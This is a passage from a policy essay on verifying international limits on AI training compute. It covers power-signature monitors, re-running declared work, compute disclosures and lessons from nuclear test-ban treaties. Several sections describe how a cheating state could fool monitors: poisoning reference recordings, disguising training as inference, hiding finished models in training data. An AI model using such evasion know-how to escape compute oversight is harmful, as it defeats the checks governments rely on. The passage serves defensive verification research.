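The remaining method doesn't estimate operations at all. Different kinds of work produce different patterns of power use and data traffic, and inspectors check whether each chip's pattern fits the work its owner declared:

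chip-hours accounted for = chip-hours with the pattern expected from verified work

This method has the most new evidence. Kimpson clamped a current sensor to the supply of a single Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of activity. The permitted work was reading prompts, generating text and sitting idle. A detection program learned only from recordings of that work and flagged anything that looked different. Kimpson then tried to hide training in five ways, such as alternating it with inference or running both at the same time. The program flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 episodes of training interleaved with inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

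These results are impressive for one chip and one small model of 168 million parameters, but the false alarm rate would be hard to manage in State A. At one false alarm per 8.8 chip-hours, a million chips would produce about 114,000 an hour. The true rate might be much lower, since Kimpson's test was short and the one alarm came while the chip was idle, but inspectors could follow up individual alarms only if the rate were a small fraction of this.

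Whoever controls the reference recordings can also disable the method. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training (18 windows) to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm level, the program entirely stopped detecting one form of hidden training. It raised no extra alarms on permitted work, so inspectors would have had no warning. Inspectors would need to watch the chips while making the reference recordings, and later test the monitor by running training that they had disguised as well as a cheat might.

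Other researchers have trained programs on examples of both training and inference. Kimpson reports that Gargiulo and Kulp identified training with 97% accuracy from a chip's current, and that Rahman and Tajdari reached 98% using readings from nine types of chip. Detection fell when a light form of training, which adjusts only a small set of added numbers, was diluted with other work, a disguise the programs had not seen. Rahman and Tajdari's detection rate dropped to 43%, and Gargiulo and Kulp's to between 48% and 88%. A further test that looked for each update to the model brought Gargiulo and Kulp's rate back to at least 98%.

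Signature matching suits a ban better than a cap. In another of Kimpson's tests, ordinary training made up 7% of the reference, and the program then flagged no part of a new training run of the same kind. Under a cap, the reference has to include lawful training, so the monitor would also accept a forbidden run, and inspectors would have to go back to counting. A ban has the same problem on a smaller scale, since runs below 10^24 FLOP remain lawful. State A could solve it by confining all its permitted training to one or two sites, so that inspectors could treat any training elsewhere as a violation.

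An alarm from Kimpson's program means only that the work was undeclared. The program flagged non-AI calculations 99.8% of the time, and data centres run such calculations, including scientific simulations. State A could move this work to ordinary processors or show inspectors the code.

### Re-running the declared work

All three methods compare measurements with declared work, so a state can hide a secret run by declaring work it never did. It might list the same job twice, submit code that includes calculations its chips never carried out, or claim to have run a large model on questions whose answers it could predict with little computation.

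Inspectors can test a declaration by repeating part of the declared computation. During training, the laboratory saves the model's weights at regular intervals and keeps the code and data. Inspectors choose an interval at random, run the same code on the same data from the saved model at its start, and check that the result matches the next saved model. For inference, they rerun a sample of the inputs.

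Inspectors would need to re-run only a small amount of computation. Suppose they could repeat any single chip-hour from State A's records, and some of the entries were made up to hide a secret run. To have a 90% chance of picking at least one false entry, they would need to repeat about 17 chip-hours under the cap, 180 under the reporting rule and 18,000 under the ban. A cluster of 1,000 chips could repeat the largest of these samples in 18 hours.

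It is harder to be sure that a match shows the declared training took place, because a laboratory could hide a finished model inside its training data and write code that copies it out at the right moment. Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors supply the framework of the training program and let the laboratory fill in only certain parts, so that the model could change only in the small steps that real training produces. They acknowledge that such defences are rules of thumb and that somebody may invent a new attack.

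An honest laboratory may also fail the test, because chips that run the same program twice can give slightly different results. For inference, engineers can apparently remove this variation with little overhead. In some training experiments, the variation was small compared with the signs of cheating, but it is uncertain how well this holds for the largest runs. The inspectors also need a computer that both sides trust, since the laboratory will not hand its model to a foreign government.

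Under a cap, saved models can also help show whether two declared runs were really one. If State A trains a model with 8×10^26 FLOP and lists a further 8×10^26 FLOP as a separate run, the later run's starting weights will show whether it continued the earlier one. Seferis and Fist, in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, call this kind of splitting "compute structuring" and expect that cloud providers could usually detect it. Distillation is harder to account for because a model trained on another's outputs starts from new weights, so the link between the two appears only in the training data. Negotiators would also have to decide whether to count the two models' training compute together.

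### Taps, logs and slower links

Some proposals would more directly record what the chips do. A network tap copies the data passing between chips so that inspectors can check it against the declared work. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, published on MIRI's website, proposes that inspectors combine taps with random checks and with calculations repeated on more than one system. The design would not need any digital component that both sides trust, which removes one of the hardest requirements.

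On-chip logging would give the fullest record. Each chip would store traces of the programs it ran, in a form its owner could not alter. Some of the necessary security features are already common, but the inspecting country has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and a million older chips may need replacing. Scher and Thiergart describe an intermediate option, a secure processor beside each AI chip that could save snapshots of the chip's memory or control which other chips it communicates with. In 2024, they thought engineers could design and test one version in under two years and fit it to existing chips.

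One simple proposal is to slow the links between groups of chips. A group of 128 might have fast connections inside but a very slow one to the outside, enough for text but not for the updates that chips exchange in training. If such a group produced 128,000 words or word fragments a second, at four bytes each, it would need to send about half a megabyte a second. An update for a model with 100 billion parameters, at one byte each, is 100 gigabytes and would take more than two days to send at that speed. Methods such as DiLoCo reduce the number of exchanges, so the limit would hinder distributed training without making it impossible.

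| Method | What it would give inspectors | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Current and power sensors | Signs of undeclared work | Tests on individual chips and simulations of data centres |
| Re-running declared work | Evidence that declarations are genuine | Training experiments, but inspectors lack a cluster that rival states both trust |
| Network taps | A record of data passing between chips | Designs, with the analysis still to develop |
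| On-chip logging | The fullest record of each chip's work | Some components in use, but unproven against a hostile state |
| Slower links | Assurance that groups can't easily train together | Needs only minor changes to existing equipment, according to Scher and Thiergart |

Research is moving quickly. More than 100 researchers and engineers met at a workshop in May 2026 to work on re-running, sensors and related methods (*AViD Workshop 2026*, 2026). But Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang write that enforcement of today's compute thresholds relies on self-reporting because there is no technical way to verify training. Zero-knowledge proofs, which would let a laboratory prove that it ran a calculation without revealing it, are a promising candidate, but according to recent studies cited by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, they are impractical at frontier scale.

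### What companies could disclose now

A November 2026 proposal from the AI Futures Project, a research group, needs less new technology. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that AI companies should regularly report how they divide their computing among research, customers and other uses, and that outside auditors should check the reports. The auditors would have to verify that the computing they can see is divided as claimed, and that there is none they can't see. Lifland thinks nearly every plan for slowing AI, short of shutting off the chips, needs something like this. A company can break almost any rule by doing the forbidden work on machines that nobody is effectively watching.

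*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes a system in which each company would keep a database of every job, recording the chip-hours, the type of chip, the time and the person or account responsible. For research jobs, it would also record the code, the datasets and links to any other jobs or AI agents that the job started. For customers' jobs, it would record the model, the amount of text and whether the output later went into training. The company would also keep transcripts, except where it has agreed not to retain a customer's data.

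The company would then convert the chip-hours to a common unit, estimate how many chips stood idle, and classify each job using both AI and human judgement. It would mainly distinguish work that makes models more capable from work that doesn't. Safety research that also improves capabilities counts as capabilities work. In Dean and Larsen's example, 64% of a company's computing goes to capabilities research and 19% to serving customers, while 7% is idle.

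A disclosure might appear every two weeks, with an estimate of its error and a list of discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that the company had classified as non-capabilities research, with each project's chance of selection proportional to the computing it used.

Suppose State A put 4% of its chips, or 40,000, into this category and hid a forbidden run there. A run using 13,000 chips would almost certainly appear in a sample of 30. A run using 130 chips would have about a 9% chance of appearing in any one disclosure and a 44% chance of appearing in at least one of six, which cover roughly 90 days. These figures assume that anyone reading the description would recognise the run, but State A would write the description and might disguise it.

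Dean and Larsen don't think this basic version is robust enough to verify a slowdown, which would give companies a strong reason to cheat. They estimate that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%, even when companies are under significant pressure to cheat. The system is only a proposal, so nobody has measured its error in a working data centre. In the version on the project's blog, Larsen and Dean (2026) say they published quickly and are not very confident in any given detail.

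The 6% estimate is also for companies, and it might be optimistic if a government were cheating, because the government could put pressure on the auditor as well as the company. The disclosures also divide computing by purpose, whereas a cap limits each training run. An inspector who knew that State A used 64% of its computing for capabilities research would not know whether that was one enormous run or a thousand small ones. Inspectors enforcing a cap would therefore need more than the published summary, such as access to the underlying database, which could show the size of each run.

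### Six per cent of State A

If inspectors do achieve a 6% error in State A, and all of that error is computing they can't explain, 60,000 H100-equivalents are unaccounted for. The table shows how quickly those chips could reach each threshold if they were all used for one secret run, and how the times would change if inspectors achieved a smaller error.

| Unexplained share | Chips | Ban (10^24 FLOP) | Reporting rule (10^26 FLOP) | Cap (10^27 FLOP) |
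|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 60,000 | 4.6 hours | 19 days | 193 days |
| 1% | 10,000 | 28 hours | 116 days | 3 years |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 12 days | 3 years | 32 years |
| 0.013% | 130 | 89 days | 24 years | 244 years |

With an error of 6%, the system could enforce the cap but not the ban. A secret run would need more than six months to reach the cap of 10^27 FLOP, over twice the 90 days that inspectors have to detect it, but it would pass the ban's threshold of 10^24 within a working day. To enforce the ban, inspectors would have to reduce the error to less than a four-hundredth of Dean and Larsen's figure. They could not enforce the reporting rule at 6% either, but an error of 1% would be low enough.

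The result for the cap has less margin than it seems. If State A added the unexplained chips to a lawful run, it could exceed the limit by 47% in 90 days. At the current growth rate of frontier training compute, that would give it a lead of about three months. Auditors would also need to keep a running total of unexplained chip use, as the IAEA does for nuclear material, because a company that hid 6% of its chip use in every disclosure would have enough compute for a forbidden run after 193 days.

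The number of chips State A has also matters. If it had more than about 2.1 million, 6% of them would be enough to reach the cap within 90 days. OpenAI alone had close to that many at the end of 2025. An agreement with a fixed cap would therefore need better accounting as countries built more data centres.

### Remedies for the ban

If better accounting isn't available, a ban could reduce the amount that inspectors have to account for. One way is to leave fewer chips in national hands. At an error of 6%, State A could keep about 2,100 chips, or 0.2% of its stock. With more than that, the unexplained share would be enough to break the ban in 90 days. If inspectors aimed to detect only runs above 10^26 FLOP, while the legal limit stayed at 10^24, State A could keep about 214,000 chips.

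The surrendered chips could go to the international laboratory or to sites that several countries run together, where State A's companies could rent them for ordinary work. Permanent foreign staff would make secret training much harder. But State A's hospitals, banks and government offices would depend on computers that other countries could switch off, and few governments would accept that. Baker and colleagues warn more generally that verification can centralise information and power if nobody restrains it.

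Another remedy is to let State A keep its chips but make them poor at training. Slowing the links between groups of chips would do this for large runs. A single group of 128 chips would need 248 years to reach the cap, so State A could exceed it only by training across many groups over very slow connections. But the same group could reach the ban's limit in 90 days without any outside connection, so the ban would require much smaller groups. A group of 16 chips would take two years to reach the limit, but it might not have enough memory to serve customers with the largest models.

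Scher and Thiergart also suggest chips that can do only inference. If they worked, these would solve more of the problem, because it wouldn't matter how many of them State A had. But companies would have to design and manufacture them, and State A would have to replace a million chips it had already bought. Reinforcement learning would also still be possible, because inference-only chips could generate the model's attempts at each task, and State A would need only a small number of ordinary chips to update the model.

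Lui reports growing interest in starting with inference-only verification and allowing verified training later, as in a plan called AI 2040. Lui sees some use in this work but cautions against betting most of the field's technical and political effort on it. The sequence makes sense for the ban in State A, because inspectors at most sites can look for any sign of training without measuring its size. It helps little with a cap, because training would continue from the first day.

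The remaining option is to shut the data centres down. In the forum post *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (December 1, 2026), David (in Somerville), who is not an expert in the field, argues that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean a shutdown, because the technical tools aren't ready to deploy. He expects such a treaty to rely on inspectors and satellites until better tools allow the data centres to restart.

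Shutting down the declared chips makes it much easier to account for their use. One of State A's sites uses about 32 megawatts when all its chips are running. A secret run on 130 chips would add 0.2 megawatts, which is less than 1% of the total and easy to miss. If the site is supposed to be off, 0.2 megawatts would stand out on the meter. Inspectors could also seal the power supply and the doors, so they would not need to know anything about models or code.

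This would be enormously disruptive, since every service that ran on those chips would stop. Switching off only the chips that did capabilities research, much of which a ban would make illegal, could still leave State A able to break the ban. If State A divided its computing as in Dean and Larsen's example, 360,000 chips would keep running. With 6% of those unexplained, State A could break the ban in 13 hours.

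Shutdown also leaves the chips in State A. If State A abandoned the agreement and switched them all on, it could exceed the ban's limit within minutes. Moving the chips abroad would prevent this, which is a reason to prefer that option despite the political difficulties.

A ban could start with a shutdown and let State A restart its chips as inspectors learned to account for them. With the 6% accounting error that Dean and Larsen hope for, about 2,100 chips could run. An error of 1% would allow 13,000. Even an error of 0.1% would allow only 129,000, so seven-eighths of State A's chips would have to stay off.

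## Deciding whether a find breaks the rule

When inspectors find chips or unexplained computation, someone still has to compare the find with the rule to decide whether State A has broken its agreement. Supporters of a monopoly have long argued that this is much easier under a ban, because if only the international body may do something, anyone else who does it is in breach, and inspectors don't need to measure the amount or guess the purpose.

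The argument comes from *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), an early American plan usually called *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*. The report proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every plant able to make bomb material. The Soviet Union vetoed a later version, the Baruch Plan, at the United Nations, so governments never tried the idea.

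### The red light

The consultants first studied a system in which countries would run their own nuclear plants, promise not to build bombs, and submit to inspection by an agency. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* records their unanimous conclusion that this would give no security. Peaceful and military work were the same for much of the process, so inspectors would have to watch every stage. One type of uranium enrichment plant would need 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as instruments. They would question scientists, and probably students, and every question would suggest that the host government was lying. The consultants doubted that good engineers would want the job.

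They proposed changing what was legal instead. If only the authority could mine uranium, it would be, in their words, "not the motive but the operation which is illegal". A mine opened by anyone else would be a "red light", and nobody would have to wait for evidence that the owner meant to misuse the ore. The same would apply to building a reactor that made plutonium.

This depended on uranium being indispensable and rich deposits being rare. The consultants accepted that control would be vastly harder if atomic energy could come from clay or iron. They also expected a secret programme to be too large to hide completely, because it would have to include every step from mining the ore to building the bomb.

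Another reason for giving the work to the inspecting body was that inspectors can't look for a process they have never heard of. This reasoning applies well to AI, because engineers at an international laboratory would know what a current frontier training run looks like. Under a cap, inspectors would have to learn this from the companies they were inspecting.

### Safe and dangerous work

The consultants thought a complete monopoly for the authority would be hard to live under and would lose support. They therefore divided nuclear work into "dangerous" activities, which only the authority could carry out, and "safe" ones, which countries and companies could carry out under light supervision.

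*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* classed work as safe if the equipment and materials physically could not contribute to a weapon without major changes, whatever the operator intended. Radioactive tracers for medicine and small research reactors easily met this test. The report classed mining uranium, enriching it, making plutonium and studying atomic explosives as dangerous.

Power reactors were the doubtful case. The consultants would call them safe if they used "denatured" fuel, which contains a material added to make it unsuitable for bombs. The authority would review each design, for example to make sure nobody could insert fresh uranium, and would send engineers to visit often. If a country diverted the fuel anyway, it might need two or three years to make a few weapons. The consultants were in effect judging a doubtful activity by how much warning its misuse would give.

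*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* does not claim that the line is sharp or permanent. It lists deciding borderline cases, and moving the line as knowledge changes, among the most difficult problems in writing the authority's charter. It leaves open which changes would need the consent of every country, which could go to a body such as the UN Security Council, and which the authority could make alone. A find is a clear warning only if someone has settled such cases beforehand.

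### Chips and uranium

A ban on frontier training forbids one use of chips but leaves the chips in national hands. This is much closer to the arrangement the consultants rejected, in which a country keeps its plutonium-making reactor for electricity and promises not to put the plutonium in bombs. The equivalent of their plan would be an international body that owned every large cluster and rented out time on it. Neither the MAGIC paper nor Forethought's note proposes this.

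So the argument doesn't help inspectors who have found only chips. All 50 of State A's sites have lawful uses but could also train a forbidden model. Slowing the links between chips would make the chips a little like denatured fuel, but even a small group of them could still reach 10^24 FLOP.

The argument is much stronger once inspectors have good evidence of a large training run. Suppose they establish that one of State A's sites spent a week training a single model on all 20,000 chips. That is about 1.2×10^25 FLOP, or 12 times the ban's limit. Even if they had overestimated the run's compute tenfold, it would still violate the ban. The same evidence would not establish a violation of the reporting rule or the cap.

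*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft from MIRI, treats motive much as the 1946 plan did. Inspectors would assume that any unauthorised AI development beyond the limits was meant to create superintelligence, whatever the developer said. They would therefore not have to argue about intentions, but a fairly small violation would bring a very serious charge.

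### Exceptions to the ban

Every exception makes it harder to tell whether a find breaks the rule. Besides the medical, self-driving and safety-testing runs already mentioned, the MIRI draft would allow runs above the limit for anything else that the head of its technical body considers safe. An inspector who found such a run would have to check whether it had a permit and whether the work matched the permit. The first check is easy, but the second may not be.

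In a hypothetical case, State A has a permit to train a medical model with 5×10^24 FLOP. Inspectors find that a tenth of the training data is about medicine and the rest is ordinary text from the web. State A replies that a medical model has to understand ordinary language to be useful to doctors. This is plausible, but the result may be a general-purpose model trained with five times the computation permitted for such a model.

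A self-driving model trained only on video and steering data would be easier to judge. Safety evaluations may be harder, because evaluators sometimes train a model to do something dangerous to find out whether it could become dangerous, so a single training run can be both permitted and forbidden work.

I think the 1946 approach suggests a better way to write these exceptions. Instead of stating what the model is for, a permit could specify the datasets, the training methods, the maximum computation and the abilities that the finished model must not have. The MIRI draft includes some of these controls. Its technical body would keep a list of approved training methods, could test finished models, and could pause a run that showed worrying abilities. If State A used a dataset or method that its permit did not list, inspectors could call that a breach without deciding what State A had intended.

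Exceptions matter less as the threshold rises. With a threshold of 10^27 FLOP, a medical or self-driving model would almost certainly be lawful without a permit, so inspectors would have few such cases to judge.

### A limit on nuclear tests and a ban on them

Nuclear testing offers a comparison because governments have negotiated both a limit on the size of tests and a total ban. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited American and Soviet underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits all nuclear test explosions, but it has not entered into force.

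Under the threshold treaty, each side had to measure the other's tests as well as detect them, and at first it could measure them only from a distance, using seismic waves. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, explains why the estimates were wrong. Analysts had worked out the relation between seismic waves and explosive power mainly from tests in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground absorbs much of the energy. The main Soviet site, in Kazakhstan, lies on cold, solid rock that transmits waves strongly, so Soviet tests looked larger than they were.

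The Reagan administration said that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation". Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, replied that analysts had not allowed properly for the geology and that the claims of cheating were incorrect. The Office of Technology Assessment found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests might appear to exceed the 150-kiloton limit, depending on the method. About as many American tests appeared to exceed it when measured the same way. Both sets of results were consistent with compliance, because if a country tests at exactly the limit, measurement error will make about half of those tests appear to exceed it.

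In 1988, the usual error in estimating a Soviet test's yield was a factor of two, so a test measured at 150 kilotons could have been anywhere from 75 to 300, with 95% confidence. Better methods could reduce the factor to about 1.5, and calibrating the Soviet site with explosions of known size could reduce it to about 1.3. Even with an error factor of 1.3, a lawful run of 9×10^26 FLOP would appear to break State A's cap of 10^27 about one time in five.

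The negotiators had expected some of this. Ifft, who was deputy head of the American delegation, recalls in *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty* that the two sides agreed not to treat "one or two slight, unintended breaches per year" as violations. They also agreed to exchange data on the geology of their sites and the size of past tests, but only after ratification. Accusations of cheating then helped to delay ratification, which also delayed the exchange of data that might have settled them. The treaty did not enter into force until December 1990.

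By then the two sides had agreed on much more intrusive methods. When one side tested a bomb above 50 kilotons, the other could lower a cable into a hole beside it and measure how fast the shock wave crushed the cable. Each country tried this at the other's test site in 1988, and Ifft reports that both were satisfied with the results.

A cap on training would need the same kind of calibration, and it would be wise to start on the first day rather than wait for ratification. The allowance for accidents makes less sense for AI. Bomb designers could not predict a test's size exactly, but a laboratory can count its own operations and stop a run before the limit. Any allowance should cover only the inspectors' errors.

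The 1974 negotiators also avoided having to judge intentions. The Soviet Union was using nuclear explosions to excavate and to put out oil-well fires, and nobody could reliably distinguish these from weapons tests. The two sides agreed to count any explosion at a declared test site as a weapons test and any explosion elsewhere as peaceful, with a separate treaty for the peaceful ones. Confining State A's permitted training to one or two sites, as suggested earlier, would make it possible to classify training runs by location too.

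A comprehensive nuclear test ban removes the argument over size, because any confirmed explosion is a violation, but small explosions are hard to confirm. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment expected that monitors could identify explosions above 10 kilotons with high confidence. Below that, a country might muffle an explosion in a large cavity, which can make the main seismic signal up to 70 times weaker. Below one or two kilotons, analysts could not be sure of telling a muffled test from the many small earthquakes and mining explosions.

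That is where the disputes have been. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Makes Noncompliance Charges* reports that the US State Department accused Russia of not keeping to a "zero-yield" standard, but said it did not know how many forbidden experiments, "if any", Russia had conducted in 2019. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* reports that in February 2026 the US official Thomas DiNanno alleged that China had hidden tests by muffling them. The US government did not immediately give further details, according to The War Zone's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges*.

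Even "zero" needed a definition in the nuclear test ban treaty. CSIS's *Decoding the Latest U.S. Report on Arms Control* describes disagreement over what counts as zero yield, and how to verify it, as central to the American debate about ratification. The United States interprets zero yield as forbidding any experiment that produces a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, however small the explosion.

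The test bans therefore only partly support the 1946 argument. A ban makes a clear find easy to judge, but it also makes very faint evidence important, and governments can argue about such evidence for decades. Under the 150-kiloton limit, both sides at least knew a test had taken place.

### An undeclared cluster of 8,000 chips

Suppose inspectors find an unregistered cluster of 8,000 H100-equivalents in State A. Sales records show the chips arrived a year ago, and nobody has produced reliable logs. The chips could have done at most 2.5×10^26 FLOP in that time.

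| Rule in State A (illustrative) | Time for 8,000 chips to reach the limit | Share of the past year needed | What the chips alone show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban (10^24 FLOP) | 35 hours | 0.4% | A violation was easy, but there is no proof of one |
| Reporting rule (10^26 FLOP) | 145 days | 40% | A violation was possible if one run took up much of the year |
| Cap (10^27 FLOP) | 4 years | Impossible in one year | The cluster can't have broken the cap alone |

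Under the ban, this find is alarming but is weak evidence of a violation. State A may say that the chips were serving customers. To clear itself, it would have to account for all but 35 hours of the year, and few honest operators keep records that complete. To prove a violation, inspectors would need evidence from the specific 35 hours in which it took place.

Inspectors can more easily check whether the cluster broke the reporting rule. A run of 10^26 FLOP would have occupied the whole cluster for nearly five months, so it should have left traces in staff schedules, saved models and electricity use. If the chips had arrived only four months ago, inspectors could tell from the delivery date that this cluster had not broken the rule on its own.

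Under the cap, the date alone shows that the cluster could not have broken the limit by itself. It might still have contributed to a larger run. In 90 days, 8,000 chips could add 6×10^25 FLOP to a declared run, which would put a model already at the cap 6% over it. The cluster could also be one of several, so the inspectors would next look for others. State A would need about 16 such clusters to reach the cap from nothing in 90 days.

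If the agreement has a separate duty to declare clusters, however, an undeclared cluster of this size would be a breach under the ban, the reporting rule and the cap alike, even if the chips had never been switched on. It is 500 times the MIRI draft's registration threshold. Inspectors would only need to count the chips and check the register.

This adapts the 1946 argument to AI by making undeclared possession the offence. It doesn't require a monopoly, and a coexistence agreement with a strict register would give a clearer sign of a violation than a monopoly agreement without one. The duty to declare would also make it hard to claim that the cluster was military or did no AI work, since the draft would count any chips that could be set up for AI.

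Similarly, the revised protocol to the Threshold Test Ban Treaty requires each side to announce its nuclear tests in advance, whatever their size. *U.S. Raises Treaty Compliance Concerns*, in Arms Control Today, reports that one of the American complaints against Russia is about this duty to notify, not the treaty's 150-kiloton limit.

A breach of the register does not prove forbidden training, and the penalty should reflect that. Three servers with eight H100s each in the same building would exceed the MIRI limit, so a university could easily break the rule by mistake. A mistake is less plausible with 8,000 chips, which would have cost about $250 million at MIRI's 2025 price.

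### Steps for ambiguous evidence

Many finds will be less clear than this. Suppose now the 8,000 chips are at a declared site, and sensors show two days of activity resembling training. State A says it was a weather simulation. If it was a single training run, it used about 1.4×10^24 FLOP, which breaks the ban but is 1.4% of the reporting threshold and 0.14% of the cap.

The first step is to ask for clarification. Under the MIRI draft, a country would have 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and five days to explain it, compared with ten days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. State A could send the job log and the simulation code. Clarification should resolve many alarms. Keeping the exchange private helps, because a government can correct an honest mistake more easily if it has not already denied the mistake in public.

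If the explanation doesn't fit, inspectors should investigate only those chips and those two days. They could re-run part of the simulation and compare its power use with the recording. The MIRI draft would also let the Executive Council order further documents and closed technical sessions.

More intrusive checks would come next, such as a challenge inspection, interviews with staff and extra sensors across the site. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Questions Russian CTBT Compliance* describes a similar sequence for nuclear tests, in which countries consult each other and an inspection team can arrive within six days of a request. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* suggested that the agency might take its evidence to a body such as the International Court, which could ask the country to admit inspectors. Going to court would be slower than a vote by the Executive Council, but no suspected country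 could veto it.

A precautionary pause would mean switching off the suspect chips and preserving their storage, without a finding of guilt. The MIRI draft already requires owners to switch off chips when inspectors can't be sure enough how they are being used. In this case the pause would affect 0.8% of State A's computing, so State A could probably move its urgent work elsewhere.

The last step is a partial penalty. If inspectors can prove only that State A kept false logs, it should face a penalty for that, such as closer monitoring or the loss of the chips involved. If the evidence of forbidden training is only half convincing, I would avoid imposing half the penalty for it, because that would be too harsh if State A did no such training and too lenient if it did.

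These steps work in this order under the cap, because 8,000 chips running for five more days would add only 0.35% of the limit. Under the ban, those five days are enough for 3.5×10^24 FLOP, and State A could finish a forbidden run before the 36-hour deadline for acknowledging the question. Under a ban, the pause therefore has to come first, while the inspectors are still asking questions, so more innocent operators will have their chips switched off.

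### The cost of a wrong accusation

A wrong accusation is most dangerous under a ban. The MIRI draft assumes that an unauthorised run over the limit is an attempt to build superintelligence, so misreading two days of power data could lead to an accusation of threatening everyone on Earth. As a last resort, the draft would allow countries with "credible evidence" to respond with cyberattacks, seizures or military strikes. The Executive Council would review these actions, but countries would not need its approval beforehand.

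An accusation can also weaken the accuser's commitment. Newsday reports that a US official, Yeaw, said the United States would return to nuclear testing on an "equal basis", with China or Russia as the standard. If the charges against those countries are wrong, the United States could be matching tests that never happened. Under an AI ban, a government that wrongly believed a rival was training in secret might start its own secret run.

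Careless news reports can also present a suspicion as a finding. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation complained that some reports had turned American "concerns" about Chinese nuclear testing in 2019 into a finding that China had tested. An inspectorate should probably publish how confident it is along with what it suspects.

Under the cap, a wrong accusation would probably start a long technical dispute like the one over Soviet tests. State A could at least answer the accusation, because both sides would agree that the run took place and could compare measurements. The main risk is that rival laboratories would not wait for the dispute to be settled. If they believed State A had trained a model at 1.3×10^27 FLOP, they would press their own governments to let them do the same.

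Wrongly accusing a laboratory of breaking the reporting rule should do the least harm. The laboratory would have to open its records, which takes time and may expose trade secrets, but large runs are lawful and a late declaration can correct most real violations. Repeated false accusations would be more serious, since laboratories that kept having to prove their innocence would stop cooperating.

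The duty to declare clusters can reduce these harms under all three rules, because it allows a narrower accusation. A government that has found 8,000 unregistered chips can accuse State A of failing to declare them, and wait until it has evidence of a forbidden model before claiming that State A trained one.

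## How much access inspectors need

To answer any accusation, State A would have to show inspectors something it would rather keep private. Inspectors may have to enter many buildings. They may have to handle secret information, such as a model's weights, its training data or the code that trained it. They may also have to watch private activity, for example by reading what customers typed into a chatbot or asking scientists what they are working on. An inspection can involve one of these intrusions without the others. Inspectors counting the chips at every university in State A would enter many buildings and learn almost nothing about AI, whereas they could learn the results of years of research by reading one laboratory's training code for an afternoon.

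### What each rule requires inspectors to see

A rule may need only some of the four checks that Baker and colleagues describe: that declarations are accurate, that declared uses are lawful, that declared chips have no hidden uses, and that there are no hidden chips.

A cap on the number of chips a country may own requires the least access, since inspectors only need to count declared chips and search for hidden ones.

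A reporting rule or a cap on the size of a run brings in the computation itself. Baker and colleagues point out that a model's training computation follows from its architecture and its training data. For an ordinary language model, a common approximation is:

training FLOP = 6 × parameters × tokens

The parameters are the model's weights, and the tokens are the words and word fragments in its training text. Training a model with 10^12 parameters on 1.6×10^14 tokens takes about 9.6×10^26 FLOP, just under State A's cap. Inspectors therefore need the parameter and token counts, which most companies now keep secret, but they don't need to know what the text was about. If they doubt the counts, they have to re-run part of the training, and then some trusted person or machine must handle the weights, data and code.

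A conditional cap also sets terms for how laboratories train the models it permits. Baker and colleagues' examples include regular tests for dangerous abilities and restrictions on models specialised for military use. To check whether a laboratory used weapons data, inspectors have to examine the data itself, along with the weights and code, because the amount of data doesn't reveal its content. If the terms also cover how a company serves the public, such as by requiring a filter on dangerous requests, inspectors have to examine customers' messages too.

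Under a ban, inspectors who can tell inference from training could in principle ignore which model a chip is running and what its users ask. Kimpson's tests of a current sensor on a single chip give some hope that inspectors can make this distinction. If they can't, they have to rerun samples of the declared inference, which requires access to the model's weights and customers' messages.

The table lists the work under each rule. The percentages are the shares that inspectors in State A could leave unaccounted for over 90 days.

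| Rule in State A (illustrative) | Hidden chips | Hidden uses of declared chips | Accuracy of declarations | Lawfulness of declared uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on chips owned | Search for them | No check | Count the chips | Compare the count with the limit |
| Reporting rule (10^26 FLOP) | Search for large and medium-sized clusters | Account for all but 1.3% | Check the size of each declared run | No further check |
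| Cap on run size (10^27 FLOP) | Search for large and medium-sized clusters | Account for all but 13%, or 1.3% to exclude a 10% overshoot | Check sizes, and whether separate runs belong together | Compare each size with the limit |
| Conditional cap (10^27 FLOP) | As for the cap on run size | As for the cap on run size | Also confirm that the weights came from the declared data and code | Test the model and examine its data, code and safeguards |
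| Total ban (10^24 FLOP) | Search for groups of 130 chips or fewer | Account for all but 0.013% | Confirm that inference is inference and that permitted runs are small | Check permits for any exceptions |

### More places or deeper secrets

The table suggests that inspectors might need access to more places and people under a ban, but deeper access to secrets under a conditional cap.

The evidence supports the expectation that inspectors need access to more places under the ban than under the cap. State A has the same 50 declared sites under every rule, so the difference comes from the search for undeclared ones. By Parshall's estimates, more than 200 times as many American sites could hide a 16-chip cluster as could hide a 2,048-chip one. Inspectors have to look for the small clusters under the ban, but mainly for the larger ones under the cap.

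The expectation about secrets is only partly right. In 90 days, State A's chips could complete at most seven runs of 10^27 FLOP, or 78 of 10^26, so inspectors would have few large runs to examine, though each might have produced one of the best models in the world. Under the MIRI draft, they would have to check the code and data for every run above 10^22 FLOP. If State A spent just 1% of its computing on permitted runs of 10^23 FLOP each, inspectors would have 780 to approve in the same 90 days. The models would be small, but a laboratory may use the same training method in a small run as in a large one, so the code could be just as valuable to a competitor.

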